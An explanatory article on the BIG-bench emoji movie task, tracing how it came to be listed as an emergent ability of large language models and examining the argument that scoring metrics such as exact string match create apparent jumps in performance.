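# The BIG-bench emoji movie task and the debate over sudden gains from scale

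## The task and the jump reported in 2022

The emoji movie task is a test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each item shows a few emojis and asks which film they describe. The task belongs to the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, a large collection of tests released in 2022. It became a common example in a dispute about how models improve as they get larger. Small models seemed unable to do the task at all, while very large ones did it well. Researchers disagreed over whether the models had changed abruptly or whether the scoring method made a steady improvement look abrupt.

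Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) begins with one item from the task and three answers to it. The simplest models produced looping text, in one case "a movie about a man who is a man who is a man". Models of medium complexity incorrectly guessed *The Emoji Movie*. The most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo* on its first try. The article does not name these models or give their sizes. Ethan Dyer, a computer scientist at Google Research who helped organise the test, told the magazine that the models' abilities surprised him even though he was trying to expect surprises. The models were trained to predict text, and nobody had set out to teach them film riddles.

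### Models, size and scaling curves

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. A film title usually takes several steps. Emojis are also converted to tokens, so a text-only model given a fish emoji receives no picture of a fish. It can learn about the emoji only from text in which people have used it.

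Model size means the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the largest version of Google's PaLM has 540 billion. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, which depends on both model size and the amount of text. *OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on a family of openly released models, approximates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens. By that measure, two small models in the paper's comparison took nearly the same compute to train. TinyLLaMA has 0.9 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens (a product of 2.7 × 10²¹), while OpenLLaMA-3B has 2.9 billion and was trained on 1 trillion (2.9 × 10²¹). A "larger" model can therefore mean one with more parameters or one trained with more compute, and readers have to check which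 measure a graph uses.

The graph is a scaling curve, which plots task score against model size or training compute, with one point per model. Many such curves rise gradually. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news item on BIG-bench, gives the average accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks for BIG-G, a family of models that Google built in-house. Accuracy rose from nearly 33% with a few million parameters to around 42% with more than a hundred billion, a gain of nine points for a more than ten-thousandfold increase in size. An average over many tasks can rise gradually even if scores on a handful of them jump.

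Those BIG-G figures come from three-shot tests, in which the prompt, the text the model receives, contains three solved examples before the real question. Giving a model a few examples this way is called few-shot prompting, and giving it none is called zero-shot prompting. The examples only show the model what sort of answer to give and don't change its parameters. The number of examples matters a great deal for the emoji movie task.

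### BIG-bench and the emoji item

BIG-bench began when Dyer and others at Google Research asked the research community for difficult and varied tasks, hoping to find the limits of language models. The name plays on the "imitation game", Alan Turing's test of whether a computer's answers could pass for a person's. The published collection had 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. The organisers wanted tasks that made sense to people, that current models could not yet solve, and that no model could solve by memorising the internet. They tested GPT-3, PaLM and BIG-G models of various sizes on the tasks, as well as human raters, who could search the web. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, no model of any size beat the best human on any task, though on some tasks the best model beat the average human.

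Running all of BIG-bench is slow and expensive, so there is an official subset of 24 tasks, BIG-bench Lite, which includes the emoji movie task. This is probably a large part of why papers with no special interest in emojis include scores for the task, since teams with a new model run the subset and report every result.

The task is to guess popular movies from emoji descriptions, and BIG-bench's keywords for it include riddle, common sense and analogical reasoning. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 100 items. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BIG-bench* shows one of them in full. The emojis are a boy, glasses and a lightning bolt (👦👓⚡️), and the five options are Harry Potter, Shutter Island, Inglourious Basterds, Die Hard and Moonlight.

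The record for this item contains the target text, "harry potter", and a list of options, with the right one marked 1 and the others 0. Testers can therefore use the item as a free-response question, where the model has to write the title without being given any options, or as a multiple-choice question, where it chooses from the list.

### Three ways to mark an answer

BIG-bench scores the free-response version by exact string match, giving 1 if the output equals the target text and 0 otherwise. On the *Finding Nemo* item, the looping sentence and *The Emoji Movie* both score 0, even though Quanta's writer could reasonably describe the second as closer. Applied to the letter, the rule could also reject a good answer, such as the full title of the first film where the target is "Harry Potter", the name of the series.

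The multiple-choice version is scored by the multiple choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For their own model, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, computed the probability of each option's full text and took the largest as the answer. If a model gives the correct option, Harry Potter, a probability of 0.25 and Die Hard 0.24, with the rest spread over three other options, it scores 1. If those two probabilities were swapped, it would score 0, though the model would have hardly changed. Blind guessing among five options scores 0.2 on average, whereas guessing a title without options scores almost nothing.

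Cross-entropy loss works differently. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, so lower is better, and for a single token it is

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct token}).$$

A model that has already written "finding" might give "nemo" a probability of 0.01. If that word is a single token, the loss on it is 4.61. A better model that gives it 0.02 has a loss of 3.91. Neither model is likely to write the title, so exact string match gives both 0. The later argument about scoring depends on this difference between the two measures.

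The number of items in a test limits how small a nonzero score it can record. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), a critique of claims about sudden abilities, calls this limit resolution and defines it as one divided by the number of items. A test with 100 items has a resolution of 0.01, so a model that can name one film in a thousand will usually score zero on it.

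### Breakthroughs

BIG-bench's organisers were particularly interested in abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. They called it a "breakthrough" when a score stayed near its floor as models grew and then rose sharply. According to Quanta Magazine, about 5% of tasks showed this pattern, which would be about ten of the 204. On other tasks, performance rose smoothly or did not rise at all. Arithmetic was a clear example of a breakthrough. Models with a few million parameters could not do three-digit addition or two-digit multiplication, but at tens of billions of parameters, some models' accuracy rose sharply. Results were similar for unscrambling the letters of a word and reading the International Phonetic Alphabet. The model size at which scores rose varied with the task and the model family.

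To find breakthroughs among so many curves, the organisers used a formula, which Schaeffer and colleagues restate under the name "emergence score". Put the models in order of size and call their scores on a task $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_N$. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\operatorname{argmax}_i y_i - \operatorname{argmin}_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\left(\{(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\}_i\right)}}.$$

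The numerator is the difference between the best and worst scores, counted as positive if the larger model scored best and negative if the smaller one did. The denominator is the size of a typical change in score from one model to the next. A large result means that the overall gain is much bigger than a typical change, so most of it must have happened in a few steps.

For example, if five hypothetical models score 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40, the steps between neighbours are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.38, and their squares are 0.0001, 0, 0.0001 and 0.1444. The median of the squares is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. The range is 0.40, so the breakthrough score is 0.40 / 0.01 = 40. If the models instead score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the range is the same, but the breakthrough score is only 4 because every step is 0.1.

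The formula uses model size only to put the models in order, so a leap between two models of similar size counts the same as a leap between two models a hundredfold apart. The result also depends on which models exist. If three more models, scoring 0.115, 0.21 and 0.305, were added between the last two in the first example, the typical step would become 0.095 and the breakthrough score would fall from 40 to about 4, with the original five results unchanged. If most of the steps are exactly zero, which can easily happen with exact string match on 100 items, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value only as a hint and check it against human judgements of the curves. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) relies on similar judgement to sort 210 BIG-bench tasks manually into emergent and not emergent.

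### The same task with options, and the average over all items

Dyer and colleagues also posed the emoji task as multiple choice. Quanta Magazine reports that the improvement was then less of a sudden jump and more of a gradual increase with complexity. The films and emojis were the same, but the question format and the marking were different. One plausible explanation is that a mid-sized model that would never produce "finding nemo" without being given options may still rank it above four other titles, and that larger models can do this on more items. The gradual improvement is some evidence against the idea that the ability itself appears suddenly at a certain size. However, Quanta gives no scores for either version, so readers cannot judge how gradual the improvement was.

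The three answers that made the task famous cannot settle this either, because a weak model will get some items right by luck and a strong one will miss some. A point on a scaling curve needs the average over all the items. Newer reports have the same weakness. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows a ByteDance model identifying *Cast Away* from a tropical island and a volleyball, and *Rocky* from an Italian flag, a horse and a boxing glove. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar success with *The Shape of Water*. Both reports present these as illustrations of success and give no average for the puzzle.

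Zeng and colleagues give averages for the models of 2022. They list their own GLM-130B, a bilingual model with 130 billion parameters, next to figures for GPT-3 and PaLM from BIG-bench's public repository. The scores use BIG-bench's "normalized preferred metric". *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) explains that 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to human experts, and that a model can score below 0 on a multiple-choice task by doing worse than chance. Some of the emoji scores are negative, which points to the multiple-choice version. If a score of 100 means that every answer is correct, and random guessing gets 20 out of 100 right, then the number of correct answers out of 100 is 20 + 0.8 × score. For nearly all the published scores, this formula gives a whole number or something very close to one, which would be unlikely if the assumptions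 were wrong. The inferred counts are in brackets.

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 1.25 (21) | 4.88 (24) | 3.75 (23) |
| GPT-3 175B | −10.00 (12) | −2.49 (18) | −1.24 (19) |
| PaLM 540B | 17.50 (34) | 88.75 (91) | not given |

Smaller models do about as well as the first two rows. *OpenMoE* lists −5.0 for a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, 3.75 for BIG-G at 8 billion and 7.5 for a variant of BIG-G. These scores correspond to 16, 23 and 26 correct answers. Guessing on 100 five-option items has a standard deviation of 4 correct answers, so neither these scores nor any in the table outside PaLM's row are clearly distinguishable from guessing.

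PaLM scores far higher than GPT-3 on the version that was supposed to rise gradually, but the two models differ in training data as well as size. The table includes PaLM at only one size, so it can't show whether PaLM's score rises suddenly or smoothly with scale. GPT-3 appears at two sizes. The smaller model's average over the 24 tasks, 5.40, matches the three-example average that Zeng and colleagues give for it, so the fair comparison is between 16 right answers at 6 billion parameters and 19 at 175 billion. A difference of three could easily come from lucky guesses, so these figures give no clear sign that GPT-3 improved with size, either gradually or suddenly. A single solved example raised PaLM's score from about 34 films to about 91, with no change in the model's size. Zeng and colleagues noticed that PaLM gained unusually much from examples across the 24 tasks, and they conjectured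 that the cause was the quality and variety of Google's private training data.

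## How the task came to be listed as an emergent ability

In 2022 Jason Wei of Google Research and fifteen co-authors surveyed abilities that large language models had and smaller ones lacked. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a plot of score against model size, the score stays close to chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the curve from smaller models.

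The claim of unpredictability goes further than the definition, because a score can stay at its floor while another measurement, such as cross-entropy loss, changes steadily and gives early evidence of the later rise. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022), a blog post for a wider audience, made unpredictability part of the definition by calling a task emergent when it "unpredictably surges" above random performance at a specific scale threshold. The paper, however, allows that better training data could bring out the same ability in a smaller model, so the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability.

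### Sorting 210 tasks by eye

Two co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They called a task emergent if its score was near random up to a certain scale and substantially above random beyond it. They set no numerical cutoff for "near-random" because, they reasoned, any cutoff would involve the same subjective judgement. They used the label only when both confidently agreed on it, and they published the full lists so that others could check them.

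The lists put 58 tasks under smooth improvement, 67 under emergent and 45 under flat, meaning no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because they had too few items or larger models did worse. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, a family of Google models for dialogue. The remaining 42 stayed near random until PaLM.

Almost a third of the tasks therefore counted as emergent, while Quanta Magazine puts BIG-bench's breakthroughs at about 5%. Different standards probably explain most of the gap, since a task can meet the definition of an emergent ability without a dramatic jump. Suppose four models of increasing size get 20, 21, 30 and 40 answers right out of 100, where guessing gets 20. A reader could fairly say that the first two are near random and the last is well above it. But the breakthrough formula gives only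 about 2.2, because the range of 20 is only about twice the typical step of 9.

Wei and colleagues also used BIG-bench's keywords to look for kinds of task that were especially likely to be emergent, and found no clear trend. The emoji movie task shows why keywords are a poor guide. Google's index of BIG-bench tasks tags it with both analogical reasoning, which was among the keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks, and visual reasoning, which had the highest share of flat ones (8 out of 13).

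### Two appendix entries and a blog post

The paper lists the emoji movie task in Appendix E.3, among 42 tasks that were emergent with PaLM, and again in Appendix F, a shorter list of 14. It gives no score for the task in either place. The paper's main figure of few-shot abilities has eight examples, but emoji movie is not one of them. Four of the eight come from BIG-bench: arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

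The task is listed again in Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The post takes 67 of its 137 entries from the sorting of BIG-bench and adds the model at which each ability first appeared. It lists emoji movie under "PaLM 64B", with the same 13 other tasks as in Appendix F, which calls the same model PaLM 62B. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a study of BIG-bench's public records, also uses both figures.

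### A smaller model that did better

Appendix F lists the tasks on which PaLM 62B scored above random while the larger GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not. The training figures below are from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which gives compute in arithmetic operations, at about six per parameter per token. Wei's list implies that PaLM 8B lacked the ability, because it shows the ability first appearing in PaLM 62B, the next larger PaLM model.

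| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Emoji movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.74 × 10²² | near random |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90 × 10²³ | above random |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | near random |
| LaMDA 137B | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ | near random |

PaLM 62B had about a third of GPT-3's parameters and less than half of LaMDA's. It used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. If either parameters or compute alone set the threshold, GPT-3 and LaMDA should have passed it first. Size still mattered within the PaLM family, since the 8B and 62B models were trained on the same number of tokens and only the larger one scored above chance.

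Wei and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for PaLM's advantage: better training data, including more multilingual text and computer code than LaMDA had, and differences in architecture. Their example of an architectural difference is that PaLM splits numbers into digits, which is unlikely to help with film riddles. The amount of training text listed in the table is another possible reason for PaLM's advantage over GPT-3, which was trained on well under half as much. It explains the advantage over LaMDA less well, because LaMDA was trained on nearly as much text as PaLM. Nobody separated these possible causes by retraining PaLM 62B with one difference removed at a time, because that would have taken too much computing.

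There is other evidence that training methods matter. The paper cites work in which a short extra stage of training with a different objective produced emergent performance on several BIG-bench tasks. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers also found that good enough data could produce some unexpected abilities in smaller models. The paper suggests that larger models have more room to memorise facts, which is plausible for a task about films but cannot explain why a model with 62 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion.

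A much larger GPT-3 might have learned to read emoji film titles without a change in design. The paper describes a similar case, a test called Word in Context, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. PaLM 540B later beat chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

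### Three points on a curve

PaLM came in only three sizes, 8B, 62B and 540B, so its performance between them is unknown. Compute rises nearly eightfold from 8B to 62B and nearly ninefold from 62B to 540B. Suppose PaLM answers 20 of 100 questions correctly at 8B and gains seven correct answers with every doubling of compute. It would reach about 41 at 62B and 63 at 540B. Although that improvement is steady, two people sorting tasks by eye would see one model at chance and a larger one well above it, and could reasonably call the task emergent.

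The heading "emergent with PaLM" also mixes two comparisons, one between model families and one between sizes of PaLM. It covers tasks on which all earlier models scored near random and at least one PaLM model did better. For three of the 42 tasks, Wei's list gives PaLM 8B, the smallest member of the family, as the first model to succeed. The flat part of those curves comes entirely from other families, and includes some models larger than PaLM 8B. The case for emoji movie is slightly stronger because one PaLM model scored at chance, but a single point before the rise can't show whether the rise was abrupt.

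Ye and colleagues tested how predictable such results are by training a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. They used a collection of 56,143 BIG-bench results. When they hid results at random, the network explained 94% of the variation in scores on the tasks labelled emergent and 95% on the others, so the emergent tasks were barely harder to predict. One of the five most predictable tasks was a form of arithmetic that Wei and colleagues had used as a leading example of emergence. Ye and colleagues suspect that the network's training data included the same jump in similar models, or in the same model with a different number of examples.

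The network was much worse at predicting a larger model's results from those of smaller models. When it was given none of the largest PaLM model's results, it explained only 15% of the variation in them, with a typical error of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the largest GPT-3, it explained 70%, with a typical error of 0.13. This supports the claim that PaLM's results were hard to foresee, but the test covered BIG-bench tasks in general and the step to 540B, while performance on the emoji movie task had already risen above chance one step earlier.

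### Which version earned the label?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* does not state whether the label refers to the free-response or multiple-choice version of the task, and Google's index tags the task as both. Ye and colleagues explain that BIG-bench chooses one preferred metric for each task, and Zeng and colleagues collected scores on that metric. Their emoji scores suggest the multiple-choice version, so the preferred metric is almost certainly the multiple-choice grade.

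This makes the label puzzling. If the two co-authors looked at the preferred metric, they called the task emergent based on the version that, according to Quanta, improved gradually. If they looked at exact string match instead, the label fits the sudden jump that made the task famous, but they must have passed over the preferred metric.

It is unclear which models Quanta was describing, but BIG-G is the best candidate for the family that answered *Finding Nemo*. A looping sentence about a man who is a man looks like the output of a very small model. Ye and colleagues give BIG-G's range as 2 million to 137 billion parameters, whereas PaLM starts at 8 billion. GPT-3 is harder to rule out because it starts at 125 million.

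The "LaMDA" in the emoji comparison is probably BIG-G as well. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes BIG-G as based on LaMDA, and the LaMDA models in the 2022 survey cover the same range of sizes. The BIG-bench records that Ye and colleagues used contain BIG-G but no LaMDA. Their table lists a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens for BIG-G, far more than the 674 billion training tokens in the survey. If the largest BIG-G model trained on more text, it used even more compute, which makes PaLM 62B's advantage more striking.

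If both identifications are right, the *Finding Nemo* answer came from a model family that the survey counts as near random on this task. One correct answer is compatible with a near-random average, but a large jump in BIG-G's free-response scores should have put emoji movie on the list for GPT-3 and LaMDA. Its place on the PaLM list fits the multiple-choice version better. On that version, BIG-G could have improved gradually while staying close to chance, since its 8-billion-parameter model got about 23 films right and a few more correct answers at the largest size would still look like guessing. The gradual curve and the "emergent" label would then describe different model families. This is the most plausible reading, but it remains a guess without scores by model size.

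### Early tests of the scoring explanation

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that scoring could make gradual improvement look like a jump, since exact string match gives no credit for a long answer until the model gets every part right. They considered this "at best an incomplete explanation" because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" compared the usual scores with cross-entropy loss on six BIG-bench tasks that were emergent for LaMDA, to check whether small models were making progress that the scores missed. On all six tasks, the loss improved with model size even while the score stayed near random. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at about the size where the score began to rise sharply.

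On the three classification tasks, larger models assigned higher average log-probabilities to both the right and the wrong answers. This is possible because their probabilities were less extreme. For example, a model that gives its preferred option 0.99 and the only other option 0.01, and is right half the time, has an average loss of about 2.31. A model that gives 0.60 and 0.40, and is also right half the time, has an average loss of about 0.71, but it is no better at telling right from wrong. In the actual tests, the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose there. An improving loss on a multiple-choice task is therefore weak evidence of hidden progress unless the probability of the right answer is also rising relative to the wrong ones.

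In the second test, the team rescored three emergent writing tasks with every BIG-bench metric. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words and phrases shared with the target, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to score similarity. The jump appeared under all of them, so the team concluded that exact string match could not fully explain it. Schaeffer and colleagues later replied that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics.

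Emoji movie cannot have been one of the six tasks in the loss test, because those were all emergent for LaMDA and it was not. The paper's text does not name the three tasks in the partial-credit test or link emoji movie to it. Metrics that count shared words would be of limited use for film titles. *The Emoji Movie* has no word in common with *Finding Nemo*, so such a metric would give it the same score as the looping sentence. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei counts both exact match and multiple-choice accuracy among the "hard" metrics that give no credit for partly correct answers. The post also acknowledges that the BIG-bench paper had found smooth improvement in the log-probability of the correct answers. The objection about scoring therefore applies to the emoji task whichever version led to its being listed as emergent.

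## The 2023 argument that scoring creates the jump

Wei and colleagues thought scoring only partly explained the jumps. In April 2023 three Stanford computer scientists, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that scoring could produce such jumps by itself, with no abrupt change in the models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer got the idea at a lecture, after noticing that many of the claimed abilities seemed to appear only when the models were evaluated in very specific ways. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

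The 2023 argument is that some ways of marking the same answers, given by one family of models on one task, will show a leap, while others will show steady improvement.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from cross-entropy loss, which usually falls smoothly as the models in a family get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law as an illustration, though they do not need this exact form:

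$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, so the loss shrinks as $N$ grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of $p$, the probability of the correct token, so $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss shrinks.

Now suppose that the target has $L$ tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact string match requires all of them to be right. Token edit distance is the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. The two measures are then roughly

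$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected edit distance} \approx L(1-p).$$

The second formula counts wrong tokens and ignores extra or missing ones. (An appendix to the paper prints it with the error rate in place of $p$, which would give a perfect model the worst possible score.) For a film title of four tokens, the formulas give these values:

| Chance of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected edit distance |
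|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.008 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.063 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.240 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.656 | 0.4 |

Each step down the table reduces the edit distance by 0.8. The same steps raise exact match by about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.42, so most of the visible gain comes in the last step.

Under the power law, a longer answer moves the accuracy curve to the right but doesn't make it steeper on the usual graph, which has model size on a logarithmic axis. Suppose each of four models is ten times larger than the last, and the loss per token starts at 2.4 and halves at each step. The chance of getting a single token right is then 0.09, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.74, while exact match on four tokens is 0.00007, 0.008, 0.09 and 0.30. The four-token scores follow the same curve as the single-token scores, but reach each value two steps later. The longer answer's curve looks more like a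 jump because more of the tested models are on its flat part.

A small test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. If a model's true exact-match rate is 0.008, a test with 100 items has about a 44% chance of recording no correct answers. At $p = 0.2$ the true rate is 0.0016, and the chance of a zero is about 85%. A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore name poor resolution as a cause of apparent jumps, along with the choice of metric and too few large models on the graph. PaLM, for example, had only three sizes.

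### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 because the public could query it. They used the four sizes that OpenAI then offered, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied two two-digit numbers or added two four-digit numbers. When the team marked each answer right or wrong, the scores for four- and five-digit answers showed a sudden jump. When they marked the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 plus 278, for which 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34.

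The team then returned to strict marking and generated more sums to measure accuracy more finely. All the models now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because each test changed only one thing. However, the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so the team would not have seen an abrupt change between those two sizes.

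### Rescoring BIG-bench

Outsiders could not query most of the other model families, so the team analysed published BIG-bench results instead. They calculated the breakthrough score under 39 metrics and found possible emergent abilities under at most five. In Wei's hand-labelled list, more than 92% of the emergent cases fell under two metrics, multiple choice grade and exact string match.

That concentration is suggestive, but how strong the evidence is depends on how often the other tasks used the same two metrics. If 90% of the smooth and flat tasks also used them, 92% would be unremarkable. The breakthrough score can also miss a large jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their breakthrough score is 8.5, which is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, despite the jump from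 20% to 90%.

The team also compared two metrics on the same tasks. They picked tasks on which the LaMDA family jumped under the multiple choice grade and looked at its Brier scores instead. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the calculation. The tester takes the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes

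$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_i (y_i - q_i)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the rescaled probability of option $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. In the earlier example, a model gave Harry Potter 0.25 and Die Hard 0.24. If each of the other three films gets 0.17, the Brier score is 0.707, and swapping the first two probabilities changes it only to 0.727. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

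A smooth Brier curve doesn't necessarily show growing ability, though, because less extreme probabilities can improve the score by themselves, as they can with cross-entropy loss. Of the two models described earlier that are each right half the time, the one that gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average Brier score of 0.98, while the one that gives 0.60 and 0.40 has an average of 0.52. This could explain some of LaMDA's smooth improvement. In later tests, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found thresholds that remained even under the Brier score.

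### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if harsh scoring can create a jump, they should be able to produce one in image models, where nobody had seen any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the curve rose suddenly. In another experiment, networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when the team scored each image separately, but when a network had to classify several images correctly to get any credit, the curve again looked like an emergent ability.

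These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but they can't show that it caused any particular jump in a language model, since a real change in ability would look the same on the graph.

The paper also offers an explanation for the jumps that Wei and colleagues still saw in their partial-credit test. In simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token, for example from 0.05 to 0.1, made ROUGE fall sharply. BLEU multiplies its match scores for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, so an answer shorter than four words can score 0 even if it is perfect. The paper's example is "hello there general", and the same would happen to "finding nemo". The explanation seems sound for ROUGE and BLEU, but it leaves out BLEURT, the trained model that Wei and colleagues also used, which showed the jump too.

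### What the paper does not claim

Schaeffer was blunter in interviews than in the final paper. In May 2023 Stanford HAI quoted him as saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The conference version says that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and allows that others may be genuine. It also says the team could not query PaLM, the model family whose results put emoji movie on Wei's list.

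The paper also warns that researchers who look at enough graphs will find a jump somewhere by chance. It counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and estimates around a million combinations, but those figures multiply to about 88,000. Even that is probably too high, because few tasks use every metric. The warning still holds with far fewer combinations.

### Film titles are not sums

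The paper's text does not mention the emoji movie task. The LaMDA comparison probably left it out too, because that comparison used tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, and Wei's list has LaMDA near random on this one. Applying the argument to film titles therefore relies on reasoning, and the rest of this section reports measured results only where it names a source.

Some of the argument also applies to the emoji movie task. Exact string match hides differences between wrong answers, and 100 riddles is a small sample. More riddles would help, but they are harder to produce than arithmetic problems, which a computer can generate without limit.

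The formula $p^L$ fits the emoji movie task less well. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption of independent tokens "is not true", but say that the resulting curves still resemble the published ones. The assumption is especially poor for film titles. The chance of writing "finding nemo" is the chance of writing "finding" multiplied by the chance of writing "nemo" after it. A model trained on a lot of text about films will easily produce "nemo" after "finding", even if it is bad at emoji riddles, so nearly all the difficulty lies in producing the first word.

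Suppose that only one token of a four-token title is hard, and that the model has a 0.95 chance of getting each of the others right. As the chance of getting the hard token right rises through 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, exact match rises from 0.26 to 0.43, 0.60 and 0.77. With four equally hard tokens, it rose from 0.008 to 0.656 over the same range. Most of the jump disappears because exact match now depends mostly on one token.

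Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar point about long outputs. They divide tokens into a few key ones with a high error rate and many that the surrounding text makes easy, so the chance of a correct output depends mainly on the number of key tokens. They built this model from other researchers' findings and did not fit it to a benchmark, so it supports the general idea but provides little evidence of the effect's size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a suitable measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. For a film title, that would usually be the loss on whichever token identifies the film.

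Scoring could still create a jump because of how the software picks its answer. If it always writes the most probable token, "finding" can rise from thousandth place to second without changing the score. When "finding" reaches first place, the model suddenly solves the riddle. This threshold can produce a jump almost regardless of the title's length.

Token edit distance would not help much, because a film title that shares a word with the correct one may be no closer to being right, whereas a sum with a wrong last digit is almost right. If every word is one token, *Finding Forrester*, a drama about a writer, is one edit away from *Finding Nemo*, while *Shark Tale*, another animated film about fish, is two edits away. *The Emoji Movie* is three edits away, and the looping sentence about a man who is a man would be much further off, mainly because it is long. An improving edit distance might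 show only that larger models had learned to give short answers. The probability each model assigns to the correct title, with no options in the prompt, would be a better measure of progress at solving the riddle.

### Why multiple choice could look smoother

Quanta's report that performance on the multiple-choice version improved gradually supports the argument less than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked the same answers, whereas moving to multiple choice changes the question. In the record that Hugging Face shows, the prompt lists the five titles, so the model only has to recognise the right one rather than recall it, and a vague link between lightning and Harry Potter may be enough. Recognition could therefore improve gradually even if recall improved suddenly.

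The result also fits poorly with part of the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues class the multiple choice grade as a discontinuous metric, one of the two that account for nearly all the emergent cases, but on emoji movie it apparently gave the smoother curve.

Guessing may be part of the reason. If a model can rule out one of the five options, its chance of guessing right rises from one in five to one in four, and it rises further as the model rules out more. Partial knowledge therefore raises its average score, even though each riddle is scored all or nothing. In the free-response version, ruling out a wrong title such as *Die Hard* earns nothing unless the model then writes the right one.

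The other likely reason is that a benchmark score is an average over items, and items differ in difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, whose authors include Schaeffer and Koyejo, model accuracy on $n$ questions as

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma\big(d_j(\theta - z_j)\big).$$

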